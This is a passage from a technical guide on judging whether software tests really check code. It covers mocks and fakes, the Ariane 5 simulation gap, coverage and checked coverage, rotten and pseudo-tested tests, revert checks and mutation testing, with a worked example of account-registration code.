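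The list of forbidden names can't cover every mistake. A plain `Mock` still accepts `was_called_with()`, for example, while an autospecced method rejects it. Yelp's *assert_called_once* (2015) describes an engineer who avoided the problem by writing ordinary comparisons such as `assert mock_restart.call_count == 1`. If someone misspells `call_count`, the test fails because the new mock created for the misspelled name doesn't equal 1. Another quick check is to rerun the test with a wrong expected address, which should make it fail.

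### Errors that never happen

Unless a programmer tells it otherwise, a mock mail client never times out, loses its connection or rejects an address. Tests that use it then say nothing about what the website does when the real client fails. The library's `side_effect` setting can make a double raise an error:

```python
def test_account_survives_mail_outage():
    mailer = create_autospec(Mailer, instance=True)
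    mailer.send_welcome.side_effect = TimeoutError
    register({"email": "ada@example.com"}, mailer)
    assert login("ada@example.com") is not None
```

With the website's current code, this test fails because `register()` doesn't catch the error. As with the missing language argument, the account is stored but the user gets an error page. The programmer has to decide whether to catch the error and send the message later or to undo the registration.

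The double has to raise the same error as the real client. Suppose the double raises `TimeoutError` and the programmer makes `register()` catch it, but the real client raises `SMTPServerDisconnected` when the server drops the connection. The test passes, but users still see the error page. To find such gaps, a reviewer can list the errors in the real component's documentation and search the tests for each one. Tests that make a double raise an error usually contain `side_effect` in Python and `thenThrow` in Java with Mockito.

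Fakes should also produce realistic errors. Trenk and Bly give the example of a database that rejects an item whose ID already exists, and say that its fake must do the same. A fake can leave out rarely used features, but it should raise an error when code uses one, so programmers notice the limitation.

### Checking results or checking calls

Careful programmers still disagree about when to use test doubles. Classical testers use real objects where possible and check the resulting state, for example by registering Ada and then looking for her row in the database. Mockist testers use doubles for the objects a piece of code works with and check the calls it makes to them.

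Steve Freeman and Nat Pryce, the best-known advocates of mocks, use them to design software as well as to test it. A programmer can write `register()` before any mail client exists and use a mock to work out what `register()` needs from one, here a single method that takes an address. The programmer then builds the real client to fit. If a test needs eight mocks, the code probably depends on too many other components. Mocks also make faults easier to locate, because a fault in one real object can make many tests fail at once.

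Trenk and Bly accept this last point but consider the failures useful, because they show that the code won't work in production. They illustrate their main objection with a class that sorts numbers. A classical test gives it 3, 1 and 2 and expects 1, 2 and 3. A mockist test replaces the sorting algorithm with a mock and checks that the class calls it with the right list. This test can't show that the numbers end up in order, because the mock doesn't sort anything. It also fails if a programmer switches to another algorithm that works just as well. Some engineers at Google call such tests "change-detector tests".

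Google's engineers moved towards the classical position after years of heavy mocking. According to Trenk and Bly, the engineers' mock-based tests were easy to write but needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs. Trenk and Bly give no figures. They add that mockist testing requires strict design rules that most of Google's engineers didn't follow, so Google's experience is weaker evidence about teams that do.

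The classical objection matters more to someone deciding whether a passing suite shows that the code works. Mocks may well have improved the design, but a recorded call to `save()` doesn't show that the database contains the row.

Trenk and Bly recommend using a real component whenever it is fast, gives repeatable results and is simple to set up. If it isn't, their next choice is a fake. Stubs are for tests that need a particular return value or error, and tests should check calls only when they can't check the result or when the number or order of calls matters. For instance, a cache should reduce the number of database queries, so its test can count them.

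They also recommend limiting such checks to calls that change something outside the code under test. Sending an e-mail is one of their examples, so the check for exactly one welcome message fits their advice. A check that `login()` calls `db.find()` wouldn't fit it, because a test can examine what `login()` returns instead.

Django has a test in which the call itself is the behaviour to check. Django's *FileBasedCache has_key is susceptible to race conditions* (2022) reported a crash in a cache that stores each entry in a file. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

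```python
def has_key(self, key):
    path = self.path_for(key)
    if os.path.exists(path):
        with open(path, "rb") as file:
            return not self.expired(file)
    return False
```

Another process can delete the file after `exists()` finds it but before `open()` opens it. The cache makes this more likely, since it deletes a file itself when it finds that the entry has expired. If several processes read an expired entry together, one may delete the file while another is about to open it. The safe version opens the file straight away and treats a "file not found" error as a missing entry:

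```python
def has_key(self, key):
    try:
        with open(self.path_for(key), "rb") as file:
            return not self.expired(file)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return False
```

Both versions return `False` for a file that was never there, so checking that result doesn't distinguish them. A test with real processes would depend on split-second timing, so Django's developers replaced `open()` with a mock and asserted that the code calls it once. Leith examined whether this test depends unnecessarily on the code's inner workings and judged the assertion justified, because the fix is to use `open()` itself to check whether the file exists.

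### What programmers mock, and why

Studies from before coding agents show how people used mocks. Xiao's *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Mocking Frameworks* summarises an earlier survey by Mostafa and Wang of 5,000 GitHub projects. Of the 2,046 projects with tests, 459 (about 22%) used a mocking framework. Testers mocked 17% of the components their code depended on.

Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2017), in *To Mock or Not To Mock?*, looked more closely at four Java systems whose developers regularly used Mockito. Three were open-source projects and one was a commercial e-learning site. Mocks appeared in 1,122 of 4,419 test classes, about 25%, but the share varied widely:

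| System | Test classes | Test classes with mocks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Framework | 2,020 | 299 | 15% |
| Sonarqube | 2,034 | 652 | 32% |
| Alura | 239 | 91 | 38% |
| VRaptor | 126 | 80 | 63% |

The researchers counted 2,568 mocked dependencies and 35,745 that weren't mocked, so mocks made up about 7%. This figure is low partly because they counted every class that a test used, including the class under test and simple helpers such as lists. They also missed handwritten doubles, because their tool looked only for Mockito's commands.

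The researchers sorted a sample of 2,178 dependencies by their role in the software to find out what developers mocked. They then interviewed three developers and surveyed 105 more people from software-testing communities. Developers often mocked components that make testing difficult. *Mock objects for testing Java systems*, a longer version of the study, lists databases and web services as typical cases. Developers preferred to use the real classes for the system's own concepts and rules, such as an order or a discount.

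SonarQube, a tool that checks code quality, has a class that reads changes to reported issues from a database. Four test classes use it. Two of them mock it because they test other code that depends on it. The other two, the class's own test and a test of a web service, use the real class with a real database. A reviewer should hope to find this mix of mocked and real use, because the mocks save time while other tests run the code they replace.

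Developers told Spadini and colleagues that it was hard to keep a mock's behaviour in line with the real class, as in the example of the changed mail client. They also complained that mocks tied tests too closely to the production code. Follow-up research, summarised in TU Delft's course material on testing, found many cases where developers had to change a test because a class's internal details had changed. The studies explain why people use mocks, but they didn't measure how many faults the mocks concealed.

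### The simulated inertial units of Ariane 5

The loss of Ariane 5's first flight, Flight 501, shows that a stand-in used for sensible reasons can still leave a dangerous gap in testing. Software modules replaced both inertial units in the simulated flights. Engineers connected a real unit in some other tests, but Lions and the board understood that these checked only the electrical connections and basic communication.

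The fault was in a calculation that each unit used to align itself before launch. One result, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, and had no protection against a larger value. The number stayed small enough on the earlier Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity increased five times as fast.

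The alignment served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it had continued for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its developers kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the number became too large and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight measurements and turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket broke up under the resulting forces.

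The engineers had originally planned to include the real units in the flight simulations and feed them artificial sensor signals. This would have run the units' complete software. In 1992, they decided to use simulated units instead, for four reasons:

- They considered the real units fully tested on their own.
- The artificial signals weren't precise enough to check the accuracy of the navigation.
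- They could simulate equipment failures only with a model of the unit.
- The real unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made them hard to connect.

The board considered these arguments technically valid, but saw a clear risk in relying on separate tests and on the unit's record on Ariane 4. It would have accepted less precise signals in exchange for a test of the whole system, because engineers could check the navigation's accuracy in other ways.

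The third reason is to test how the system handles failures, which is also why programmers make a mock mail client time out. The simulations included equipment failures and the recovery from them, but the board found that the Ariane programme's engineers had concentrated on random hardware failures. A second unit is a good remedy for those, but it doesn't protect against a software fault if both units run the same software.

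According to the board, the engineers could have included almost the entire inertial system in the simulations, and the failure "could have been detected" if they had. Detecting it would also have required realistic data, because the fault appears only at Ariane 5's higher horizontal velocity. The supplier's tests lacked Ariane 5's trajectory mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with Flight 501's actual trajectory and reproduced the chain of events that led to the unit's failure.

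## Reading coverage figures

A reviewer can trace the fixtures and mocks of a few tests by hand, but not those of a suite with thousands. Coverage tools automate part of this work by recording which production code ran during the tests. This record shows whether the suite meets the reachability condition, but not whether it meets the other three.

### How a tool records lines and branches

While the tests run, the Python tool coverage.py notes each line that the interpreter executes. Java tools such as JaCoCo insert small recording instructions into the compiled program instead. Afterwards, the tool divides what ran by what could have run, leaving out comments and blank lines. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, give the two usual formulas:

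- Line coverage = executed lines / executable lines × 100%
- Branch coverage = executed branches / all branches × 100%

A branch is one possible outcome of a decision, so an `if` has two. If the line `if connected:` is followed by `send(message)`, with no `else`, a test with a working connection runs both lines. This gives 100% line coverage but only 50% branch coverage, because no test ran the code without a connection.

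Some industries require stricter coverage, such as the modified condition/decision coverage that the standard DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software. Tests must show that each part of a compound condition can change the outcome on its own. But a test can run a branch and still pass when the branch is wrong, as Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain point out in *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026).

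The website's account code shows how this happens. The version below has a new function, `greeting()`, and numbers for the lines inside functions:

```python
class User:
    def __init__(self, email):
        self.email = email               # 1
    def save(self):
        email = self.email.lower()       # 2
        if db.find(email):               # 3
            raise DuplicateEmail(email)  # 4
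        db.insert(email)                 # 5

def register(form, mailer):
    User(form["email"]).save()           # 6
    mailer.send_welcome(form["email"])   # 7

def login(email):
    return db.find(email.lower())        # 8

def greeting(user):
    return "Hello, " + user.email        # 9
```

The suite consists of the login test with the seeded row and a test of the greeting. In the testing framework pytest, a function marked as a fixture runs before any test that names it as a parameter:

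```python
@pytest.fixture
def ada():
    user = User("ada@example.com")
    user.save()
    return user

def test_greeting(ada):
    assert greeting(ada) == "Hello, ada@example.com"
```

Each test starts with an empty database. The login test runs only line 8. The greeting test runs lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 during setup and line 9 afterwards.

| Function | Lines | Login test | Greeting test | Whole suite |
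|---|---|---|---|---|
| `__init__()` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `save()` | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 (75%) |
| `register()` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `login()` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `greeting()` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 1 (11%) | 5 (56%) | 6 (67%) |

The suite covers 75% of `save()`, but both tests would still pass if a programmer deleted the method's body. `greeting()` reads the address from the `User` object rather than the database, and the login test supplies its own row.

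The figure coverage.py prints would be even higher, because it also counts the six `class` and `def` lines, which run when Python loads the file. With those included, the suite covers 12 of 15 lines, or 80%. A test that only imported the file would reach 40% without calling any functions.

### Separating tests, setup and changed lines

Recording coverage separately for each test recovers some of the lost information. With the plugin pytest-cov, two commands are enough:

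```
pytest --cov=accounts --cov-context=test
coverage html --show-contexts
```

The resulting report shows which tests ran each line of `accounts.py`. For line 5, it lists only `test_greeting`, whose name has nothing to do with saving. The label ends in `|setup` because pytest-cov distinguishes code that ran in fixture functions from code that ran in the test itself. A reviewer can therefore see that `save()` ran only during setup.

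This separation depends on how programmers write their tests. If `user.save()` were the first line of `test_greeting` instead of part of a fixture function, its label would end in `|run`, as if it were the action. Shared setup also distorts the figures, because when several tests use a fixture that runs only once, the tool credits its lines to whichever of them ran first.

Reviewers can also look at coverage of only the changed lines, which tools such as diff-cover calculate. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines and its tests cover 90% of them. If a programmer adds 50 lines without any tests, total coverage drops only to 89.6%, but coverage of the changed lines is 0%. Google has made coverage part of its developers' normal workflow. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Ivanković and colleagues reported better tests and more efficient code review there.

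An unrelated test can still cover changed lines. If a programmer removes `.lower()` from line 2, the greeting test runs the new line during setup, so coverage of the change is 100%, even though Ada can no longer log in if she registers with capitals.

### Assertions that never run

Most teams measure coverage only for production code, but the same tool can also measure the test files. Nearly every line of a test should run, so a gap there deserves attention:

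```python
def test_everyone_gets_newsletter():
    send_newsletter()
    for user in db.all_users():
        assert newsletter_sent_to(user)
```

A test that makes its assertion inside a loop over a fixture's users will pass without checking anything if the fixture creates no users. Coverage of the test file reveals this by showing that the assertion line never ran. This figure is best kept separate from production code coverage, since test files usually score close to 100% and would raise the total.

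In *Rotten Green Tests* (2019), Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues gave that name to passing tests with assertions that never execute. They searched for them in mature projects written in Pharo, a language descended from Smalltalk. Their tool, DrTest, finds every place where a test can call an assertion, including in helper methods and inherited code, then records which calls happen when the tests run. It identified 294 of 19,905 tests as rotten, about 1.5%. Some had gone unnoticed for at least five years. The researchers report that the tool missed none but raised some false alarms, such as when a test used an assertion only under certain conditions.

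Rotten tests also occur outside Pharo. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that found 427 of them in 26 open-source Java projects. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) reports them in Python too, along with real faults in Pharo and Python code that rotten tests had hidden.

Test frameworks commonly treat a test as passed if it reports no failure, so a test can pass without running its assertions. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) explains this problem and adds a detector for such tests to Google Test, a C++ framework. The detector requires neither changes to the tests nor a separate tool. In other languages, coverage of the test files is a reasonable substitute, but it misses assertions that run without checking anything. For example, the line `assert all(newsletter_sent_to(u) for u in db.all_users())` runs and passes even when there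 are no users, because `all()` returns true when given no items.

### Counting only code that an assertion depends on

Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, proposed counting a line only if it contributes to a value that an assertion checks. Their tool records a test run and then works backwards from each assertion. It includes a line if a later line used a value it wrote (a data dependency) or if it decided whether a later line ran (a control dependency). It repeats this for every line it adds. The result is called a dynamic backward slice:

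- Checked coverage = lines in at least one assertion's slice / all lines that could appear in a slice × 100%

In the greeting test, the assertion checks the value from line 9, which used the address stored by line 1. In the login test, the assertion depends on line 8. Checked coverage is therefore 3 of 9 lines, or 33%, compared with ordinary coverage of 67%. The difference is lines 2, 3 and 5, the part of `save()` that ran only during setup. Schuler and Zeller warn that setup often causes such differences, so a reviewer examining a single test should look only at the code that test is meant to check.

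One example is a parser in Jaxen, a Java library. A test ran 83% of the parser's statements, but the parser's checked coverage was 0%. The test was still useful because the parser would have raised an exception if any of the test's inputs had contained a syntax error. But no other test in the main suite used the parser, so the parser could have returned nonsense for valid input without any test failing.

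In all seven Java projects that Schuler and Zeller examined, checked coverage was lower than statement coverage. Commons-Lang had 73% checked coverage and 99% statement coverage, and Joda-Time had 50% and 81%. XStream had the widest gap, 28% and 94%, partly because the tool couldn't trace a component that manipulates memory directly. When the researchers removed three quarters of the assertions at random, checked coverage fell by 36% on average and the mutation score (the share of small deliberate faults that the tests catch) fell by 29%. Statement coverage fell least.

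A weak assertion counts as much towards checked coverage as a strong one. In the Jaxen test, asserting only that the parser's result isn't null would raise checked coverage from 0% to 65%. JavaSlicer, the tool Schuler and Zeller used, is also dated and needs Java 6 or 7. Its successor, Slicer4J, produced no usable output for three of the eleven projects on which Rahman and colleagues tried it.

Rahman and colleagues therefore replaced the tracing with an experiment. Their tool, Veritas, records which tests reach each branch, forces the decision to go the other way and reruns those tests. It counts the original outcome as checked only if the change makes a previously passing test fail. In the eleven projects, the tests covered 32,944 branch outcomes, and 18.2% of these could be reversed without any test failing. Even among methods with complete branch coverage, 33.2% contained at least one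 such outcome.

In the commons-cli library, tests cover all eight branch outcomes of a method that describes a command-line option as text, but seven of those outcomes can be reversed without any test failing. The tests assert only that the text exists and starts with a certain prefix.

Stronger assertions wouldn't close all these gaps. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of the unnoticed outcomes. Eleven needed a different input, as in the infection and propagation examples earlier, and only two produced a visible difference that no assertion checked. In eight, the change didn't affect the relevant result, for example because it only skipped a shortcut. The last was a measurement error.

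The researchers also tested how reliable slicing is on six projects where they could compare both methods. In 19% of the cases that slicing had counted as checked, the tests still passed when the researchers reversed the outcome. An assertion can depend on a line without being strict enough to fail when the line is wrong.

### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

Researchers have long disagreed about whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. In 2014, two studies presented at the same conference reached opposite conclusions.

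In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, from the developers' tests of five large Java programs. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between the two was between 0.79 and 0.95 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

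Larger suites have higher coverage and also kill more mutants, so size alone might explain the correlation between the two. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero in Joda-Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 in Apache POI. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested code but shouldn't be used as a quality target.

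In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), Gopinath and colleagues compared the test suites of about 250 Java projects instead of drawing many suites from a few projects. They found that statement coverage predicted mutant kills well. They also argued that this design was closer to practice, because developers usually judge one suite rather than compare several.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, by Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), rejects the method of comparing random suites of equal size. Developers add tests to exercise more behaviour, not to reach a set number of random tests, and the suite grows as a result. Size and coverage therefore rise together, and holding one fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between the other and fault finding.

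Chen and colleagues found a further statistical problem in a similar study that used real faults. Suppose a pool contains N tests, of which K detect a certain fault. A random suite of n tests then finds the fault with this probability:

- p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b tests from a. For one fault in the Closure compiler, N was 6,068 and K was 23. A random suite containing 10% of the tests has a 91% chance of finding this fault. Since nearly all suites find it, the results vary little, and even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.56. A researcher who didn't know this limit could mistake a strong relationship for a weak one.

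Chen and colleagues built test suites by adding a test only if it increased coverage. For 231 real faults in Java projects, these suites were more likely to find the fault than random suites of the same size. Coverage is therefore a useful guide to which test to add next, but that doesn't make it a good measure of a finished suite, especially once coverage stops rising. After it stopped rising in the experiment, selecting tests that killed more mutants improved fault finding further.

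In a newer study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 AI models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known faults. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also found more of the faults, with a correlation of 0.86. Fixing the suite size at five or ten tests barely changed this. But the comparison rests on only 13 model configurations, and among suites from the same model the correlation was usually below 0.2, which is the more relevant figure for a reviewer judging a single suite.

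When the models saw the faulty code, coverage was a poor predictor in every comparison. One method should have treated two pieces of text as equal even if Java stored them in different types of object, but the faulty version returned `false`. A model given this version wrote a test that expected `false`. Such a test runs the faulty code and raises coverage, but fails only when someone corrects the mistake.

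In another study, summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, Kochhar and colleagues examined 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. This is weak evidence about the tests themselves, because widely used projects probably receive more bug reports whatever their coverage.

Whether tests check the code seems to be more informative than whether they run it. Rahman and colleagues planted new faults in code that depended on the branch outcomes they had studied. Where reversing an outcome had not made the tests fail, the tests were also more likely to miss the new fault, by 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points depending on the project.

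### What low and high coverage mean for a reviewer

Low coverage is strong evidence of a gap, but which lines the tests miss matters more than the percentage. In the account code, the tests never run line 4, which rejects duplicate addresses, or either line of `register()`, so they provide no evidence that anyone can register.

Before relying on a low coverage figure, a reviewer should check that the tool recorded all the code that ran. For example, coverage.py needs extra configuration to record code that runs in a separate process. If a test starts the web server in a separate process and registers a user through it, `register()` may run without being recorded.

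High coverage shows only that the code ran, not that the test data and assertions could expose a fault. It also doesn't reveal missing code. A suite can cover every line of `register()` even though the function doesn't handle a mail server failure, because coverage counts only lines that exist.

What a coverage figure indicates also depends on the type of test. A system test, which runs the whole application, can execute thousands of methods and check only the final page. In *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, an analysis by Teamscale, a company that sells code-quality tools, the weakest suite of system tests had a 28.5% chance of discovering a fault in the code it ran. Coverage was a better indicator of fault detection for unit tests, which run only one or a few methods.

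A minimum coverage figure, such as 80% for every change, can prevent completely untested code, but a programmer can meet it by calling functions without checking their results. For important code, a reviewer should look for a test that runs it outside setup and an assertion that would fail if its result were wrong. The suite above has neither for `save()`, despite covering 75% of it.

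## Breaking the code on purpose to see whether tests fail

Coverage shows that a test ran a line, but not that the test would fail if the line were wrong. A reviewer can find this out by putting a fault into a copy of the code and running the tests again. If they still pass, they can't detect that fault. Four checks work this way, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Deliberate change | Test runs | Common false alarm |
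|---|---|---|---|
| Stub a function | Remove its whole body | One or two per function | The function is too trivial to need a test |
| Revert a fix | Bring back the code from before a bug fix | Two per test, or three if the test still passes | The commit also changed things the test doesn't cover |
| Mutate the changed lines | Add one small fault per copy, in lines that a commit changed | One per fault | The fault makes no difference to users |
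| Mutate everything a test runs | Add one small fault per copy, anywhere the test goes | One per fault, with many more faults | The test only passes through the faulty code on its way to something else |

### Removing a function's body

The first check replaces a function with a stub that does nothing:

```python
def save(self):
    return None
```

The reviewer reruns the tests and then restores the original code. Both tests of the account code still pass with this stub, although the suite covers 75% of the method.

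The stub has to be silent because an exception would make the greeting test fail during setup, even though no assertion depends on what `save()` does. That failure would show only that `save()` ran, whereas a silent stub shows whether any test depends on its effects.

There are two ways to turn this check into a figure, one for tests and one for functions:

- Vacuous-test rate = tests that still pass on the stubbed code / tests that passed on the real code × 100%
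- Pseudo-tested rate = functions whose removal makes no test fail / functions examined that the tests run × 100%

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) compare tests written by people with tests written by AI agents. They replace each function body with a stub and count the tests that still pass. Stubbing every function in the account code makes both tests fail, because `login()` and `greeting()` return nothing. The vacuous-test rate is therefore 0%, and the method does not reveal the gap in `save()`.

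The second figure does reveal it. Apart from the constructor, the tests run three functions: `save()`, `login()` and `greeting()`. When these are stubbed one at a time, the tests still pass only for `save()`, so the pseudo-tested rate is one in three. Niedermayr and colleagues introduced the term "pseudo-tested" for such functions in 2016.

A stub may return the right answer by accident, so in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) tried two return values for most simple types, such as true and false, or 0 and 1. They counted a method as pseudo-tested only if the tests passed with every stub. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls a method partially tested if the tests pass with just one of the two Boolean stubs.

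Vera-Pérez and colleagues found pseudo-tested methods in all 21 Java projects they examined. Overall, 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the rate ranged from 1% in commons-cli to 46% in SCIFIO, a library for scientific images. Niedermayr and colleagues had earlier reported higher rates, from 6% to 53%, partly because they included methods that developers had already marked as obsolete. A project with a low rate can still have weak tests. Commons-cli contains the method in which Rahman and colleagues found that nearly all the branches could go the wrong way without a test failing.

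Some of the gaps were easy to repair once the stub had exposed them:

- **Two empty outputs:** A class in commons-io copies data to two output streams. Its test wrote some data and checked that both streams held the same content. With the writing method emptied, both streams were empty and therefore equal. The repaired test compares each stream with the expected data.
- **An assertion inside a mock:** A test in Amazon's Java toolkit used a stand-in for a network socket, with the assertion inside one of the stand-in's methods. When the researchers emptied the code under test, it no longer called that method, so the assertion never ran. They moved the assertion into the test itself.
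- **No assertion:** A test in commons-codec compared pairs of names but ignored the results. When the researchers added the missing assertion, it failed on the first pair, because the test data was wrong.

The lead developers of three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods and considered only 30 worth more testing. The rest included generated code, debugging messages and methods of a line or two. Methods that check inputs or do central work were usually worth testing further. The discussions took 3 hours and 21 minutes, about two minutes per method, so false alarms, though common, take little time to dismiss.

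The *Descartes* (2018) tool automates this check for Java and presents it as a compromise between coverage and the more expensive checks below.

### Reverting the fix that a test was written for

When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test that should fail if the bug returns. Reverting the fix brings back the real bug. Leith applied this check to hundreds of tests from Extractor, Django and pandas:

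1. Check out the commit that added the fix and the test, and confirm that the test passes.
2. Restore the production files to their state before the commit, but keep the new test.
3. Rerun the test. If it fails, the verdict is EFFECTIVE.
4. If it passes, rerun it with a coverage tool. The verdict is SURVIVED if the test ran any of the changed code and UNREACHED if it ran none.

For a fix in `accounts.py`, where `abc123` stands for the commit, the first three steps look like this:

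```
git checkout abc123
pytest test_accounts.py::test_registered_user_can_log_in
git checkout abc123^ -- accounts.py
pytest test_accounts.py::test_registered_user_can_log_in
git checkout abc123 -- accounts.py
```

Suppose the fix added `.lower()` to `save()`. The verdict then depends on how the test prepares its user:

| What the test does | After the revert | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts a row for `ada@example.com` and logs in | Passes without running `save()` | UNREACHED |
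| Registers `ada@example.com` and logs in | Passes after running `save()`, because the address has no capitals | SURVIVED |
| Registers `Ada@Example.com` and logs in | Fails | EFFECTIVE |

In each of the three projects, between 95% and 98% of the tests examined were effective, meaning that they failed after the revert.

Leith defines UNREACHED as a test that can't reach the changed code with any input its design allows. But the procedure decides this from a single run, so a reviewer still has to read the test to see whether other inputs would reach the changed code. One pandas commit corrected a typing error in code that converts between two integer types. The test converted in the direction where the code finds the result before reaching the faulty line, so it could never expose the mistake.

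An UNREACHED verdict doesn't always mean the test is defective. Extractor's only UNREACHED test checks that no note about packages appears when there is no package. The test worked as described, but it doesn't use a check that the commit had added.

Leith examined the tests that had passed after a revert and found that more than half of these alarms were harmless, with no real defect in 4 of 8 cases in Extractor, 10 of 15 in Django and 8 of 15 in pandas. In one Django commit, the change affected only Oracle databases, but the test ran on SQLite. Another commit reorganised the code that sorts query results without changing the order, so a correct test had to pass on both versions.

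A failing test can be misleading too. If a commit introduces a new function, reverting it makes every test that calls the function crash, however weak the test's assertions. One Django test was supposed to check a user's session after a password change but never changed the password. It still counted as effective because it called a function that was missing from the reverted code. A reviewer should check whether an assertion failed or the program crashed.

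### Mutating the changed lines

A revert tests only one fault. Mutation testing runs the tests on many mutants, which a tool creates according to rules called mutation operators. Google uses five, which Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues describe in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021). Written in Python, typical examples are:

| Operator | Original | Possible mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` | `a - b`, `a * b` |
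| Replace a logical connector | `a and b` | `a or b`, `False` |
| Replace a comparison | `a > b` | `a >= b`, `True` |
| Insert a unary operator | `b` | `not b` |
| Remove a statement | `db.insert(email)` | `pass` |

To check a commit, the tool takes the lines it changed, creates mutants of them and runs the tests that reach each mutated line. A test kills a mutant by failing on it. Most tools also count a crash or an endless loop as a kill. If all tests pass, the mutant survives. The mutation score summarises the results:

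- Mutation score = killed mutants / valid mutants × 100%

Mutants that don't compile aren't valid, and strictly speaking, neither are equivalent mutants, which behave like the original for every input. For example, a tool could replace `if db.find(email):` in line 3 of the account code with `if db.find(email) is not None:`. Since `find` returns either a row or `None`, no test can pass with one version and fail with the other.

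No program can recognise all equivalent mutants, so many stay in the denominator and make a score of 100% impossible. For example, Pasternak and colleagues remove only the mutants that don't compile.

Other mutants change something that nobody should test. Petrović and colleagues give the example of a Java list created with room for 16 items instead of 64. A test could detect the difference, but it would fail whenever someone tuned the program's memory use. Removing a cache is similar, because the program still returns the same answers, but more slowly.

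Speed sometimes matters, though. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found a method that made the logic solver Sat4j faster, but the 68 tests that ran it gave the same results without it. The lead developer considered this a real gap and added a harder test in which the optimisation made a difference.

The main drawback is the time it takes to run the tests. If a suite takes 5 minutes, running all of it on 1,000 mutants takes nearly three and a half days. Mutating only changed lines and running only the relevant tests shortens this, as does testing a sample of the mutants. Pasternak and colleagues used at most 120 mutants per project. With a random sample of that size and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

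### Ten mutants of the account code

The following ten mutants show what changes when a programmer repairs the fixture of the login test. The repaired test registers Ada instead of inserting a finished row:

```python
def test_registered_user_can_log_in():
    register({"email": "Ada@Example.com"}, Mock())
    assert login("Ada@Example.com") is not None
```

The greeting test stays the same, and each test starts with an empty database. The line numbers are those from the section on coverage.

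| No. | Line | Mutation | Seeded row | Repaired fixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, `save()` | Remove `.lower()` | Survives | Killed |
| 2 | 3, `save()` | Change the condition to `not db.find(email)` | Killed | Killed |
| 3 | 3, `save()` | Change the condition to `False` | Survives | Survives |
| 4 | 4, `save()` | Remove `raise DuplicateEmail(email)` | Survives | Survives |
| 5 | 5, `save()` | Remove `db.insert(email)` | Survives | Killed |
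| 6 | 6, `register()` | Remove the call to `save()` | Survives | Killed |
| 7 | 7, `register()` | Remove the call to `send_welcome()` | Survives | Survives |
| 8 | 8, `login()` | Remove `.lower()` | Killed | Killed |
| 9 | 8, `login()` | Return `None` | Killed | Killed |
| 10 | 9, `greeting()` | Replace `"Hello, "` with empty text | Killed | Killed |

The mutation score rises from 40% to 70%, although the suite still has two tests and two assertions. The newly killed mutants are the ones that would stop Ada from logging in after she registers. Line coverage also rises, from 67% to 89%, but only the list of mutants shows which mistakes the suite can now detect.

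### Mutating everything a test runs

The check that takes the most computation records which production code a test runs and mutates all of it, including code that nobody has changed for years. For Extractor, Leith created 2,791 mutants for 249 tests this way, about 11 per test. Mutating only the lines changed in each test's commit had produced 695 mutants for 234 tests, about 3 per test.

A low score for a single test can be a false alarm. The greeting test runs most of `save()` during setup but is only supposed to check a greeting, so mutants 1, 3 and 5 survive it. Leith's tool was meant to exclude setup code and shared libraries for this reason, but individual tests still killed only 46% to 50% of the mutants in the three projects.

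Other tests in the suite may kill a mutant that one test misses. Leith cites an earlier experiment on the Java build tool Ant in which the whole suite killed 44 of 55 mutants, while the tests responsible for the mutated methods killed only 35. To judge a suite, a reviewer should run all the relevant tests on each mutant. Scores for single tests are useful for finding weak tests.

### Finding out why a mutant survived

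A surviving mutant has missed one of the four conditions in the RIPR model, unless it is equivalent to the original. The remaining three survivors in the account code each have a different cause:

- **Mutant 4 is in code that no test reached.** Line 4 runs only when someone registers an address twice.
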